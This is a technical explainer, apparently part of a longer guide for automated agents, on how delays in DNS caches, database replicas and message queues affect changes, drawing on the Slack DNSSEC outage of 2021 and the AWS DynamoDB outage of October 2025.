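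The figures are ten years old and describe particular programs, so they don't show how common such gaps are today. The method also works better for some errors than others. Imitating the later use of a backup path quickly shows that the path doesn't exist. But Cloudflare's list contained valid addresses that belonged to a different service, so checking each address would have found nothing wrong. Catching the error would have required a rule that no other service should list the resolver's addresses.

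### What an agent can find out before a change

The published propagation time is the easiest fact to obtain, and it means the arrival of a change is *bounded by documentation*. It applies only to a change that works, and does not limit when a fault in the change will appear or how long recovery will take.

The engineers who run a service can often see what stage a release has reached when its customers cannot. Before making another change, an engineer can check whether an earlier one is still spreading, whether the protection system has blocked anything, and whether any pause on updates is about to end. Front Door customers don't have this information. The customer whose change set off the events of 7 October could not have known that Microsoft was testing a new control plane.

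The agent should also check whether anything uses the setting yet. If nothing does, a successful release is almost no evidence that the setting is correct, and the agent should find out what will be the first to use it. At Cloudflare, this check would have led to the new service and then to its list of addresses. The error lay dormant for 38 days, but the list was readable throughout. An engineer about to attach the test location could have read which addresses the change would move, and would probably have recognised 1.1.1.1 among them.

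The bug in Front Door's clean-up code was different. A reviewer looking for counting errors in the source code might have found it. But the crash was *not determinable in advance* for someone about to change a routing rule, who had no reason to look there and would have seen a working system on every status page and health check available on 29 October.

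## How long do caches and DNS keep serving the old answer?

Even after a change has reached all of a service's servers, some users may still get the old version, because caches between them and the servers hold copies of earlier answers. A cache normally keeps serving its copy until the copy's time to live (TTL) runs out, and an agent can often look up the TTL before making a change. But an answer may pass through several caches, and the owner of the data does not always choose how long they keep it.

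### How a DNS answer ages

When someone opens www.example.com, the following steps turn the name into a numeric address:

1. The browser requests the address from the operating system, which may have a copy in its own cache. A home router may have one too.
2. If neither has a copy, the request goes to a recursive resolver that serves many users. This may be the internet provider's own or a public one, such as Google's 8.8.8.8 or Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1.
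3. If the resolver has no copy, it queries the servers at the root of DNS, which direct it to the servers for .com. These direct it to the authoritative servers for example.com, which hold the owner's records.
4. An authoritative server replies with the address and a TTL, say 300 seconds. The resolver stores the answer and passes it on.

If another user requests the same name 100 seconds later, the resolver returns its copy with the remaining TTL of 200 seconds. A forwarder, which passes requests on to a resolver, inherits the resolver's current TTL, according to *The Far Side of DNS Amplification*, a 2021 paper on attacks that misuse DNS servers. The copies therefore expire together, at most 300 seconds after the authoritative server sent the answer.

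Many TTLs are short. *XDRI Attacks* (2022) found that 14% of the address records of popular domains had a TTL of up to 60 seconds and 55% had one under 5 minutes.

One DNS lookup can involve several cache lifetimes (TTLs). In *What came first*, Neuteboom explains how Cloudflare's resolver handles aliases, using an example in which the alias from www.example.com to cdn.example.com has a TTL of 3,600 seconds and the address of cdn.example.com has a TTL of 300. Resolvers pick up a changed address within 5 minutes, but if the owner points the alias at a different company's servers, some may keep using the old company's servers for an hour.

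### Adding up the lifetimes

If each cache counts only the time since it received its own copy, the longest possible delay is the sum of the caches' lifetimes. Suppose a delivery network keeps copies of a news article for 3,600 seconds, a reader's office proxy for 300 and the reader's browser for 60, for a total of 66 minutes. The delivery network fetches the article at noon, and the site corrects it one second later. The proxy can fetch the old version just before 13:00, and the browser can fetch it from the proxy just before 13:05. The reader may see the error until almost 13:06.

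If the caches pass on the age of the copy, the proxy receives an article that is already nearly an hour old. That is over the proxy's 300-second limit, so the proxy can't store it for reuse. The old version disappears by 13:00, and the worst-case delay is the longest lifetime of any single cache.

Web caches are supposed to work in this second way. The web's caching standard, *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), defines an `Age` header that adds up the time a response has spent in every cache on its route, plus its time in transit. Not all software has followed the standard. In *Cache*, Nakamura (June 2024) proposed a patch to add the standard's age calculation to a web server's cache, which suggests that the cache lacked it before. An application that stores answers in its own memory for a fixed period also restarts the clock, unless its programmer has allowed for their age.

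The same arithmetic explains why lowering a TTL doesn't help straight away. Suppose an address record has a TTL of 86,400 seconds (24 hours), and an engineer plans to move the site to a new server. At 9:00 on Monday, the engineer lowers the TTL to 300. A resolver that fetched the record at 8:59 has a copy with the old TTL and won't fetch another until 8:59 on Tuesday. If the engineer moves the site at noon on Monday, some users may go to the old server for up to 21 hours. If the engineer waits until after 9:00 on Tuesday, all users should reach the new server within 5 minutes of the move.

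### Answers that something does not exist

Caches also store negative answers. The standard *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) requires a resolver that caches anything to also cache the answer that a name does not exist and the answer that a name exists but has no record of the requested type.

A "does not exist" answer contains no record to carry a TTL, so its lifetime comes from the SOA record, which holds general settings for the zone (the part of DNS that one owner manages). The lifetime is the lower of the SOA record's own TTL and its MINIMUM field. If these are 3,600 and 1,800 seconds, resolvers may repeat "does not exist" for 30 minutes. Andrews suggests that resolvers cap this lifetime at one to three hours by default, and warns that values over a day have caused problems. Resolvers may also cache a failure to get any answer, but for no more than 5 minutes.

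Negative caching can make a lookup cause a delayed effect. Suppose an engineer looks up shop.example.com through the office resolver at 10:00 to check that nobody is using the name, then creates it at 10:05. The resolver stored the negative answer at 10:00, so colleagues may be unable to open the new site until 10:30. Querying the authoritative server directly would have avoided the delay.

### Resolvers that shorten or extend a lifetime

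The zone owner sets a record's TTL, but a resolver's operator can override it. *Stalloris* (2022) published a record with a TTL of 48 hours and measured how soon resolvers fetched it again. Most applied a lower maximum of their own. This rarely causes trouble, because it makes changes arrive sooner.

Records kept longer than the TTL their owner set are more of a problem. *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025) found rare cases in which public resolvers returned a longer TTL than the owner's, but no firm explanation. More commonly, resolvers keep records longer on purpose. Lawrence, Kumari and Sood (2020), in *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency*, changed the definition of the TTL so that a resolver may use an expired record if it cannot refresh it. They suggest keeping expired records for one to three days and recommend capping TTLs at 7 days.

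This keeps sites reachable while their DNS servers are down, but it can surprise someone who has just made a change. Suppose a company moves to a new DNS provider and switches off the old servers. A resolver that still has the old provider's details may be unable to refresh its copies, and could keep using a record with a 5-minute TTL for three days. In BIND, a widely used DNS server program, an early version of this feature went back to a name's old fixed address after the name had changed to an alias. This happened when both records had expired and the authoritative servers were unreachable.

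A user can't easily tell that an answer is stale. The standard recommends returning expired records with a TTL of 30 seconds, so they look like ordinary short-lived records. Its developers considered adding a signal to mark stale answers but rejected it as "too much bother to implement for too little perceived value".

Web caches have stricter rules. They may use an expired copy only if they cannot reach the site, or if the site or the user has explicitly allowed it. A site can forbid the use of expired copies with the `must-revalidate` instruction. But if a site sets no lifetime, a cache may estimate one as a fraction of the time since the page last changed. Fielding and colleagues give 10% as typical. At that rate, a cache could treat a page last changed 200 days ago as fresh for another 20 days.

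### Rules that browsers hold

A site's owner can clear the site's own caches, but not those in visitors' browsers. Saving a new version of a page doesn't clear the browsers' caches either because, according to Fielding and colleagues, a request that changes a page removes old copies only from the caches it passes through.

A browser can store a permanent redirect, which sends visitors from one address to another, and follow it without contacting the old address again. Suppose a company redirects its shop page to a supplier's site and gives the redirect a lifetime of a year. If the contract ends after a month and the company removes the redirect, earlier visitors may still go straight to the supplier for another eleven months. The company can't send their browsers a correction because those browsers no longer contact the old address. A shorter lifetime at the start would have limited the problem.

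An HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) rule can last even longer. It tells a browser to use only encrypted connections to a site, and an example in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) lasts a year. A site can extend the rule to all its subdomains. If example.com does this, browsers that have stored the rule will no longer open an old staff page at intranet.example.com that works only without encryption.

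The year starts again with each visit, because the standard requires browsers to renew the expiry date every time they receive the rule. *Question regarding RFC 6797* quotes this requirement. The engineer who wrote it found the standard unclear, because an earlier passage seems to tell browsers to update the rule only when its contents change. If a site stops sending the rule on 1 June, someone who visited on 31 May keeps it until the following 31 May.

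To cancel the rule, the site must send it again with a lifetime of zero. Browsers ignore this instruction unless it arrives over an encrypted connection without errors, so a site whose security certificate has lapsed cannot cancel the rule until it has a valid one. Even then, a browser receives the cancellation only when its user next visits the site.

### Slack's outage of 30 September 2021

Slack lost part of its traffic for 24 hours because its engineers were wrong about the lifetime of one record. They were introducing DNSSEC, which lets resolvers check that DNS answers are genuine. The owner of a zone signs its records and publishes the public keys for checking the signatures. The parent zone, .com in Slack's case, holds a DS record containing a fingerprint of one of those keys. If a DS record exists, resolvers that check signatures must reject any answer that lacks a valid signature.

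Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes two earlier attempts to sign slack.com, on 7 and 8 September. The engineers reversed both before publishing a DS record, and neither reversal caused harm. The clock times in the following account of the third attempt come from van Dijk (2021), in *slack.com bogus*, a mailing-list thread in which DNS engineers discussed the outage as it happened.

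1. **Signing.** Slack signed slack.com and the parts of it that a second DNS provider managed.
2. **Soak.** The engineers waited three hours and tested the domain from many places and with many resolvers. All the tests passed.
3. **Publication.** Some time between 12:55 and 15:30 UTC, they published the DS record in the .com zone. The tests passed again.
4. **First reports.** Soon afterwards, some customers reported that they could not reach Slack.
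5. **Withdrawal.** The engineers removed the DS record. Nearly an hour later, error rates had not changed.
6. **Un-signing.** By 17:24 UTC, they had also removed the keys and signatures, to return to the last healthy configuration.
7. **Failure.** Resolvers around the world began to reject every answer for slack.com.

Slack's engineers knew that removing the keys was dangerous while a DS record was in use. On expert advice, they believed that resolvers never cached DS records from .com, and that withdrawing the record would therefore take effect immediately. But the .com zone gave the record a lifetime of 24 hours, which Slack could not change. Google's resolver applied its own limit of 6 hours. Resolvers with a cached copy still required the signatures that Slack had just deleted. Amazon's DNS management website shows a warning about this risk, but the engineers did not see it because they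 worked through Terraform, a tool that applies settings from files.

The 24-hour lifetime would also explain why withdrawing the record seemed to have no effect. Resolvers that had cached it were still checking signatures an hour later, so the original problem continued. The engineers took the lack of improvement as a reason to remove the keys, but they needed to wait another 23 hours before doing so.

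One participant in the thread blamed the withdrawal of the DS record. Van Dijk replied that withdrawing the record does not break a domain, but removing the keys before cached copies of the record expire does. The timeline supports him, since the widespread failures began only after the domain was un-signed.

The original problem was an incomplete negative answer. Slack used a wildcard record, which gives the same answer for any name under slack.com that has no record of its own. When a browser requested a newer type of address (IPv6) for app.slack.com, Amazon's DNS service correctly replied that there was none, but the signed reply didn't show that the name had an older type of address. Some resolvers, including Google's, cached the reply and treated the name as having no address at all. Slack's earlier DNSSEC rollouts had not shown the fault because those domains had no wildcard records.

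Slack asked internet providers to clear their caches and used Google's and Cloudflare's public pages for clearing a domain's cached records. This helped most customers within hours, but users of smaller resolvers had to wait. At 21:06 UTC, Schaumann (2021) queried the resolvers on a public list and found that 219 still had the DS record and 638 did not. Part of the recovery from an AWS outage in October 2025 also had to wait for cached DNS records to expire.

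Slack might have recovered sooner by restoring its keys and signatures without the DS record, a suggestion by another engineer, Michael Sinatra, that Dukhovni (2021) discussed in the same thread. Sinatra estimated that this would take effect in about 5 minutes, when the cached answers that there were no keys expired. Waiting for the cached DS record to expire would take another 17 hours. Slack decided against Sinatra's suggestion, partly because its engineers now thought their own zone might set the DS record's lifetime, in which case another failed attempt would restart the 24-hour wait.

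Slack later concluded that restoring the signatures would not have helped, because Amazon would have generated a new key for signing the records. This is doubtful. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that zones typically use two keys, one that signs the records and a second that signs the first key. The DS record identifies only the second key, which Slack expected to recover. Resolvers should therefore have accepted a new record-signing key once any cached copies of the old keys had expired.

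Slack tried again the next year. Elvira (2022), in *Slack.com DNSSEC on Feb 12th 15:00 UTC*, told network operators eight days in advance when the DS record would appear and asked them to report any trouble.

### When a cache hides a failure

Old answers can also make a bad change look harmless. At about 19:30 UTC on 5 May 2026, the registry for Germany's .de domains began publishing faulty signatures. According to Neuteboom and colleagues, failures at Cloudflare's resolver jumped immediately, then rose steadily over three hours as cached records expired. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* reports that failures rose in the same way on 3 July, when Albania's registry replaced the key for .al while the root zone's DS record still pointed to the old one.

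An engineer who tests a change through a resolver may therefore be testing the old record. Querying the authoritative server tests the new record but does not show how resolvers will treat it.

### Which lifetimes a lookup reveals

Most of these lifetimes are *readable now*, provided that the agent checks the right place.

| Stored copy | Who sets the lifetime | Read-only check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DNS record | The zone's owner | Query the authoritative server for the full TTL, or a resolver for the time left on its copy |
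| "Does not exist" | The zone's owner | Read the SOA record and take the lower of its TTL and MINIMUM |
| DS record, or the parent's list of a domain's DNS servers | Usually the registry that runs the parent zone | Query the parent zone's servers |
| Web page or redirect | The site, or the cache if the site sets none | Read the `Cache-Control`, `Expires` and `Age` headers |
| HSTS rule | The site, with a fresh start at each visit | Read the `Strict-Transport-Security` header |

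A resolver's reply gives the time left on only one cached copy of a record, and other copies may expire later. In a test that Slack published, two queries to Google's resolver 25 seconds apart returned remaining lifetimes of 2,370 and then 2,382 seconds. A single copy would have counted down to 2,345, so the replies probably came from different caches behind the same address. An agent should therefore plan for the full TTL rather than the time left on the copy it sees.

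An agent can also check whether a resolver has a cached copy, without making it fetch one, by turning off the "recursion desired" setting in the query. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) verified this method on 646,212 resolvers, 69% of which had a cached address for a popular time service. More than twice as many did not respond to any query. The contents of those caches and the rules stored in visitors' browsers are *held by others*.

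Before they started, Slack's engineers could have found the 24-hour lifetime by querying the .com servers for the DS record of slackb.com, where they had already introduced DNSSEC. That record almost certainly had the same lifetime. They could not have found it from the TTLs in Slack's own zone, because the DS record was in the .com zone.

A standard published in June 2025, *Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP) Mapping for DNS Time-to-Live (TTL) Values* (Brown, 2025), could make such lifetimes adjustable. It defines a way for a domain's registrar, the company that registers it for the owner, to read the registry's minimum, default and maximum TTLs and request a different value. One purpose is to allow fast rollback of DNSSEC changes. In one of the standard's examples, a DS record has a TTL of 300 seconds instead of the default 86,400. The extension works only where the registry supports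 it, and an owner would have to lower the TTL before publishing the record, because copies already in caches keep the old TTL.

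## When does a write become visible to everyone who reads?

Unlike a cached copy, a database replica has no TTL to limit how long it can be out of date. While an update is spreading between replicas, two people reading the same record may get different values. An agent that checks a record before acting may therefore see an old value, and even a current value can change before the agent acts.

### Why a read can return old data

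In many databases, one primary copy accepts every write and forwards it to secondary copies. Replication lag is the time a write takes to appear on a secondary copy. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a kettle from £30 to £25, and the primary copy confirms the change immediately. If a secondary copy is two seconds behind, customers whose requests go to it still see £30 for those two seconds.

Other databases have no primary copy. A machine called the coordinator sends each write to every copy and reports success once a set number have confirmed it. For a read, it waits for a set number of copies to answer and returns the newest value among them. The read returns old data if none of those copies had received the latest write.

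An eventually consistent read may return a state even older than the previous value. In an example from AWS's SimpleDB documentation, two clients set an item's colour, first to red and then to ruby, and both writes succeed. A read may then return ruby, red or nothing. An empty result may therefore mean only that the record has not yet reached the copy that was read, even if the agent has full permissions.

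### What one user can rely on

Some eventually consistent systems add session guarantees, which limit what a single user can see before the copies agree. Freitas, Leitão and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Consistency of Online Services*, define four:

- **Read your writes:** a user's reads include everything that user has already written.
- **Monotonic reads:** once a user has seen a write, it does not disappear from that user's later reads.
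- **Monotonic writes:** everyone sees a user's writes in the order in which the user made them.
- **Writes follow reads:** if someone reads a question and posts a reply, nobody sees the reply without the question.

In a 2016 study, programs in Oregon, Tokyo and Ireland posted and read messages on four online services for about a month each. Users failed to see their own posts at some point in 99% of the tests on Facebook's news feed and 22% of those on Google+. Posts that a user had already seen disappeared in 46% of the tests on Facebook's news feed and 25% of those on Google+. The tests found no consistency violations of any kind on the blogging service Blogger.

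Replication lag does not explain all of these results. Facebook's feed shows a selection of posts that may interest the user, so it may have left some out. In Facebook's groups, a user's posts appeared in the wrong order in 93% of tests, mostly because the service reversed posts made within the same second. The Google+ results are better evidence of lag, since users far from each other sometimes took more than ten seconds to see posts in the same order. Both companies later withdrew the interfaces tested, so the figures don't show how common such violations are today.

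A system can provide monotonic reads by always sending a user to the same copy, as long as that copy keeps working. An agent that opens a new connection for each check may reach a different copy each time and lose the guarantee. An agent also can't use session guarantees to determine when other people will see its changes.

### The quorum rule

In a system without a primary copy, the risk of reading an old value depends on how many copies exist (N), how many must confirm a write (W), and how many must answer a read (R). If R + W > N, every read includes at least one copy that has the latest confirmed write. For example, with three copies and two confirmations, only one copy can lack the write, so any two answers include the new value.

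Operators often choose smaller numbers because waiting for fewer copies is faster. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, reported that the database Cassandra used N = 3 and R = W = 1 by default. If a read happens before the write has spread beyond the first W copies, and each set of R copies is equally likely to answer, the probability of missing the write is:

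C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the sets of R copies that all lack the write, and the bottom counts all sets of R copies. With N = 3 and R = W = 1, two of the three copies lack the write, so the probability is 2/3. Requiring two confirmations instead of one reduces it to 1/3.

A reader who can tolerate a slightly old value is less likely to get one that is too old. If writes go to random copies and never spread further, the probability that a read misses all of the last k versions is the probability that it misses a single version, raised to the power k. If the probability of missing a single version is 2/3, a read misses all of the last ten less than 2% of the time.

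### How long the old value lasts

These probabilities are upper limits, because the coordinator sends each write to every copy and the slower ones soon receive it. Bailis and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a read returns the latest value if it starts a given time after the write is acknowledged. They called this probabilistically bounded staleness.

One model of replicated data has four delays: the time for a write to reach a copy, for the confirmation to return, for a read request to reach a copy, and for the answer to return. A copy returns old data if the read request arrives before the write. Suppose a write reaches copy A in 1 millisecond and the confirmation takes another millisecond to return, so the coordinator reports success after 2 milliseconds. The same write takes 10 milliseconds to reach copy B. A read request that reaches B 5 milliseconds after the write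 began gets the old value, although the coordinator has already reported success. If B answers before the other copies, the user receives that old value.

The researchers ran this model many times with random delays. Its predictions matched tests on a three-server Cassandra system with an average error of 0.28%. They then used response times from LinkedIn and the workplace network Yammer to simulate a system with N = 3 and R = W = 1.

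| Source of the response times | Reads with the latest value immediately after a write | Wait until 99.9% of reads have it |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 milliseconds |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 milliseconds |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 milliseconds |

Yammer's long wait came from a few slow writes. Half of its writes took under 6 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 131. In practice, Yammer required two confirmations for each write and two answers for each read, so the quorum rule protected its users from this delay. The simulations assumed normal operation, and a failed machine or network link can make the delay far longer.

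An agent can't tell from an ordinary read whether the value is old. According to Bailis and colleagues, knowing this at the time of the read requires strong consistency, which guarantees that a read returns the latest completed write.

### Which services still have a delay

Some services that once had this problem now offer strong consistency. Amazon S3, a file storage service, was eventually consistent until AWS announced strong consistency on 1 December 2020. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Strong Consistency*, once a write or deletion succeeds, any later read returns the latest version of the file, and lists of files are current. Advice to wait before reading a new file back from S3 is therefore outdated.

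Changes to S3 bucket settings can still take time to spread. AWS's *Enabling versioning on buckets* warns that versioning, which keeps old versions of files, may take up to 15 minutes to take full effect when first turned on. Until then, requests for new or updated files may fail with a "not found" error. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes before writing or deleting anything in the bucket. A deleted bucket may also remain in lists for a while, according to AWS's *Why do I still see my Amazon S3 bucket*.

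Other storage products accept S3 commands but don't guarantee the same behavior. NetApp's *Manage StorageGRID bucket consistency* describes a consistency setting for each bucket. By default, new files are visible immediately, but changes to existing files are eventually consistent. An agent can look up this setting before acting.

DynamoDB lets the agent choose between an ordinary read and a consistent read each time. According to AWS, an ordinary read just after an update may return the old data. A consistent read avoids this but costs more. Consistent reads aren't available for a global secondary index, which is a copy of a table's data organised for a different kind of search, so an agent that searches one may miss a recent change.

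Changes to access permissions can take much longer. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, last updated in August 2026, gives these times:

- An edit to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes, but may take 7 minutes or longer.
- A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes, but may take hours or longer. Removing someone generally takes longer than adding them.

Until the change has spread, someone who has lost a role may still be able to use it. To block a stolen account quickly, an administrator should add a policy rule that denies it access, as well as removing it from any groups. Blocking the account can take longer than 7 minutes, so the administrator can't assume that it is blocked by then.

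AWS gives no figure for how long changes to its own permissions take to spread, but its *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to check that a change has spread before live systems depend on it. On a forum for Terraform, the tool that Slack's engineers used, a user called dinvlad reported in *Eventual consistency for aws_iam_role_policy* having to wait one or two minutes and then apply the same file again. Telling Terraform to grant the permission first did not solve the problem. A user with a similar problem on Google Cloud suspected that Terraform treated the permission as ready as soon as the request to create it succeeded.

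### When a correct check goes out of date

Strong consistency ensures that a value is current when an agent reads it, but the value can change before the agent acts. Suppose an agent lists a folder at 14:00 and finds only test files. While it plans a clean-up, a colleague saves a contract there at 14:05. The agent deletes the folder at 14:10, including the contract, even though its check was correct at 14:00. Waiting for a person to approve the deletion would leave more time for such changes.

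An out-of-date check of this kind caused the AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025. DynamoDB uses DNS records to direct requests to load balancers, machines that share requests among servers. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them, labelled A and B below, interfered with each other:

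1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, then began updating DynamoDB's addresses one by one. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. Unusual delays forced A to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B quickly applied one of the newer plans to every address, then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
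4. At the same time, A applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region, overwriting the newer one.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. This removed every numeric address from the DNS record, and programs could no longer find DynamoDB.

The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. It left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

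In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely questioned why the clean-up would delete records that were in use. AWS's account suggests that the clean-up selected plans by age without checking whether any address was using them. The account does not explain why Enactor A was so slow or mention whether the same sequence had happened before.

### The effects that continued after the repair

Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 am and restored all the records by 2:25 am. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as cached DNS records expired. DynamoDB's copies in other regions had also fallen behind. They fully caught up at 2:32 am, almost three hours after the failure began, but other effects lasted much longer.

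EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, uses a program that checks each physical machine every few minutes. Each check renews the machine's lease, and a machine without a lease can't host new virtual servers. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during its outage, although virtual servers that were already running continued to work. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers began limiting new work and restarting the program's machines at 4:14 am, and every lease was back by 5:28 am.

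Customers could start new servers again, but each server needed network settings before it could communicate. The program that distributes these settings had a large backlog and was running slowly by 6:21 am, so some new servers started without a working connection. Delivery times for the settings returned to normal at 10:36 am.

The system that checks the health of AWS's network load balancers began using new servers before their network settings had arrived. Its checks alternately failed and passed even when the equipment was healthy, so it repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. At 9:36 am, engineers stopped failed checks from automatically removing capacity. They turned automatic removal back on at 2:09 pm, after EC2 had fully recovered at 1:50 pm.

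AWS gives 2:20 pm as the end of the event, but some databases in Redshift, its data-analysis service, stayed unavailable for longer. Login credentials on some of their machines had expired during the outage, so Redshift tried to replace the machines but couldn't start new ones. Staff restored the last of the databases at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 25 hours after they had repaired DynamoDB's DNS records.

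A customer could not have predicted the outage from DynamoDB's normal behaviour. AWS's engineers could have seen from the code that Enactor A checked its plan only once and that EC2's leases depended on DynamoDB. They would probably have needed a large-scale test to predict that the lease renewals would overload the management program. AWS had no established procedure for this failure and has since said it is building tests for the recovery process.

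### Checking at the moment of writing

The most reliable protection against an out-of-date check is to make the check part of the write. In a conditional write, the database tests a condition and makes the change in a single step, so nothing can change in between. Suppose an agent reads that a shop has one kettle left. It can tell the database to reduce the stock to zero only if the stock is still one. If another customer has just bought the kettle, the write fails.

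A version check, also known as optimistic locking, can detect changes that have since been reversed. Each record has a version number that increases with every update, and the agent asks the database to write only if the number hasn't changed since it read the record. If someone buys the last kettle and returns it, the stock is one again but the version number has increased. Educative's *DynamoDB Consistency and Correctness* recommends both conditional writes and optimistic locking to prevent conflicting writes.

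AWS could have blocked Enactor A's write by checking, at the moment of writing, that the plan was newer than the one already at that address. A second rule could have stopped the clean-up from deleting a plan in use. After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting them.

| Remedy | What the agent knows before acting | What remains uncertain |
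|---|---|---|
| Reading from an up-to-date primary copy, or using a consistent read | The latest value at the time of the read | Whether the value will change before the action |
| Conditional write | The database will refuse the write if the condition is no longer true | Whether the write will succeed |
| Version check at the moment of writing | The database will refuse the write if anyone has changed the record | Whether the write will succeed |
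| Waiting for the published delay | When the change should have reached every copy, if the provider gives a maximum | When it will arrive, if the provider gives only a typical time |

A conditional write protects only the data its condition covers. If an agent changes a price only if the product's version number hasn't changed, the database won't detect a simultaneous change to the tax rate in another table. The agent would need a transaction, which groups several checks and writes so that they all succeed or all fail.

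Even after a conditional write succeeds, other people may still read the old value from a replica, or secondary copy. An agent with permission can check the current replication lag before making a change. In PostgreSQL, for example, the `pg_stat_replication` view on the primary copy shows how far behind each connected replica is. The lag may still increase before the new write reaches the replicas. An agent that reads from a replica too soon may conclude that its write failed and repeat it.

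## What happens to messages and requests already on their way?

An agent that repeats a write because the first attempt seemed to fail may later find that both took effect. The first request may only have been slow to arrive or waiting in a queue. A request or message can also arrive after the system has changed, as when a program installed on Tuesday processes a message written on Monday.

### How a message queue works

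A producer is a program that adds messages to a queue, and a consumer is a program that removes them. For example, a shop's website may add a message for each order, and a warehouse program later turns that message into a packing label. The website receives an acknowledgement when the queue has stored the message, which may be long before anyone packs the order.

SQS, Amazon's queue service, handles a message in these steps:

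1. The producer sends the message, and SQS stores copies on several servers. The producer can delay delivery by up to 15 minutes.
2. A consumer requests work and receives the message. SQS keeps the message but hides it from other consumers for a period called the visibility timeout. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, this is 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most.
3. The consumer does the work and deletes the message.
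4. If the consumer crashes or takes too long, the message becomes visible again and another consumer can receive it.
5. If consumers keep receiving the message without deleting it, SQS can move it to a dead-letter queue, where engineers can examine it. The default limit is 10 deliveries, according to AWS's *set-queue-attributes*.

Under at-least-once delivery, a queue may deliver a message more than once to avoid losing it. Duplicates can appear even when the consumer works correctly. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery*, if a server holding a copy of a message is unavailable when the consumer deletes the message, that copy survives, and SQS may deliver it again.

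Slow consumers also cause duplicates. Suppose printing a label normally takes 20 seconds, but a slow database increases this to 70 seconds. With a 30-second timeout, a second consumer can receive the message after 30 seconds and a third after 60, while the first is still working. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes how overload can start this process and how the extra copies then add to the overload. An engineer who makes a database query slower may cause duplicate labels without changing the queue.

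A dead-letter queue adds delays of its own. In a standard SQS queue, a message's age counts from when the producer first sent it. In an example from AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS*, a message spends one day in the main queue before moving to a dead-letter queue that keeps messages for four days, and SQS deletes it three days after the move. If engineers fix the fault before SQS deletes the messages and return them to the main queue, SQS treats them as new and mixes them with current ones, according to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*. An address change that a customer made on Monday could then overwrite one made on Wednesday.

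Changing a queue's settings can affect messages already in it. If an engineer shortens how long Amazon SQS keeps messages, SQS may delete older ones within 15 minutes. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS delay queues*, a change to the delivery delay applies to messages already waiting in a FIFO (first in, first out) queue, but not to those in a standard queue.

### When an old message meets new code

Suppose a billing program reads messages containing a customer number and an amount, and a new release also requires a currency. Messages queued before the release have no currency, so the new program rejects them. Retrying doesn't help, because the messages stay the same. A change that causes no error can do more harm. If the release instead changes the unit of the amount from pounds to pence, the new program accepts an old message for £50 and charges 50p.

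The mismatch can also occur when old code receives a message from new code. GitLab, which makes software for storing and developing code, uses a program called Sidekiq to run background jobs from a queue. GitLab's *Sidekiq Compatibility across Updates* explains that during an upgrade some servers run the new version while others still run the old one. A new server may queue a job with an extra input, and an old server may then pick it up and fail to run it.

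GitLab's developers therefore add an input to a job over three releases. In the first, the job accepts the new input but has a default value for it. In the second, the rest of the program starts sending the input. In the third, the developers remove the default. They also delete a type of job over three releases. They first stop queuing it and make it do nothing, then remove any leftover messages, and finally delete the code.

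This works only if old messages leave the queue between releases. SQS can keep a message for up to 14 days. A company that releases code every day could complete all three steps in that time and remove the default while messages that need it are still waiting.

### How long a backlog takes to clear

When a consumer stops and producers continue, the queue can take much longer to recover than the stoppage lasted. Suppose producers send 1,000 messages a second and the consumer stops for an hour. By the time it restarts, 3.6 million messages are waiting. The consumer can process 1,200 a second, but 1,000 new ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only 200 a second. Clearing it takes 18,000 seconds, or five hours. In general:

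clearing time = length of stoppage × arrival rate ÷ (processing rate − arrival rate)

Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. At 2,000 messages a second, the consumer would clear the same backlog in one hour, which matches the Amazon Builders' Library rule that recovering from an hour's outage takes another hour at double the capacity. At 1,050 messages a second, it would take 20 hours.

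The backlog also delays messages sent after the repair. If the consumer processes the queue in order, a message sent just after the restart waits 50 minutes, and one sent two and a half hours later waits 25 minutes. Such backlogs prolonged the AWS outage of October 2025.

Some of Amazon's systems set old messages aside and process fresh ones first, because customers prefer current data. New messages then go through quickly, while some sent during the stoppage wait for hours. This can reverse the order of related messages. If a customer places an order during the stoppage and cancels it after the restart, the system may process the cancellation before the order.

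### Why a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

A request sent directly to a service can also wait in a queue inside that service. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns that long backlogs can cause a server to process requests the client has already given up on. A request that has timed out may still take effect later, so the agent can't tell whether to send it again.

An idempotency key lets a sender retry a request without guessing whether an earlier attempt went through. The key is a unique label that the sender attaches to the request and reuses on every retry. The service carries out the first request it receives with that key and saves the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the saved result without repeating the action. Stripe, a payment company, rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed.

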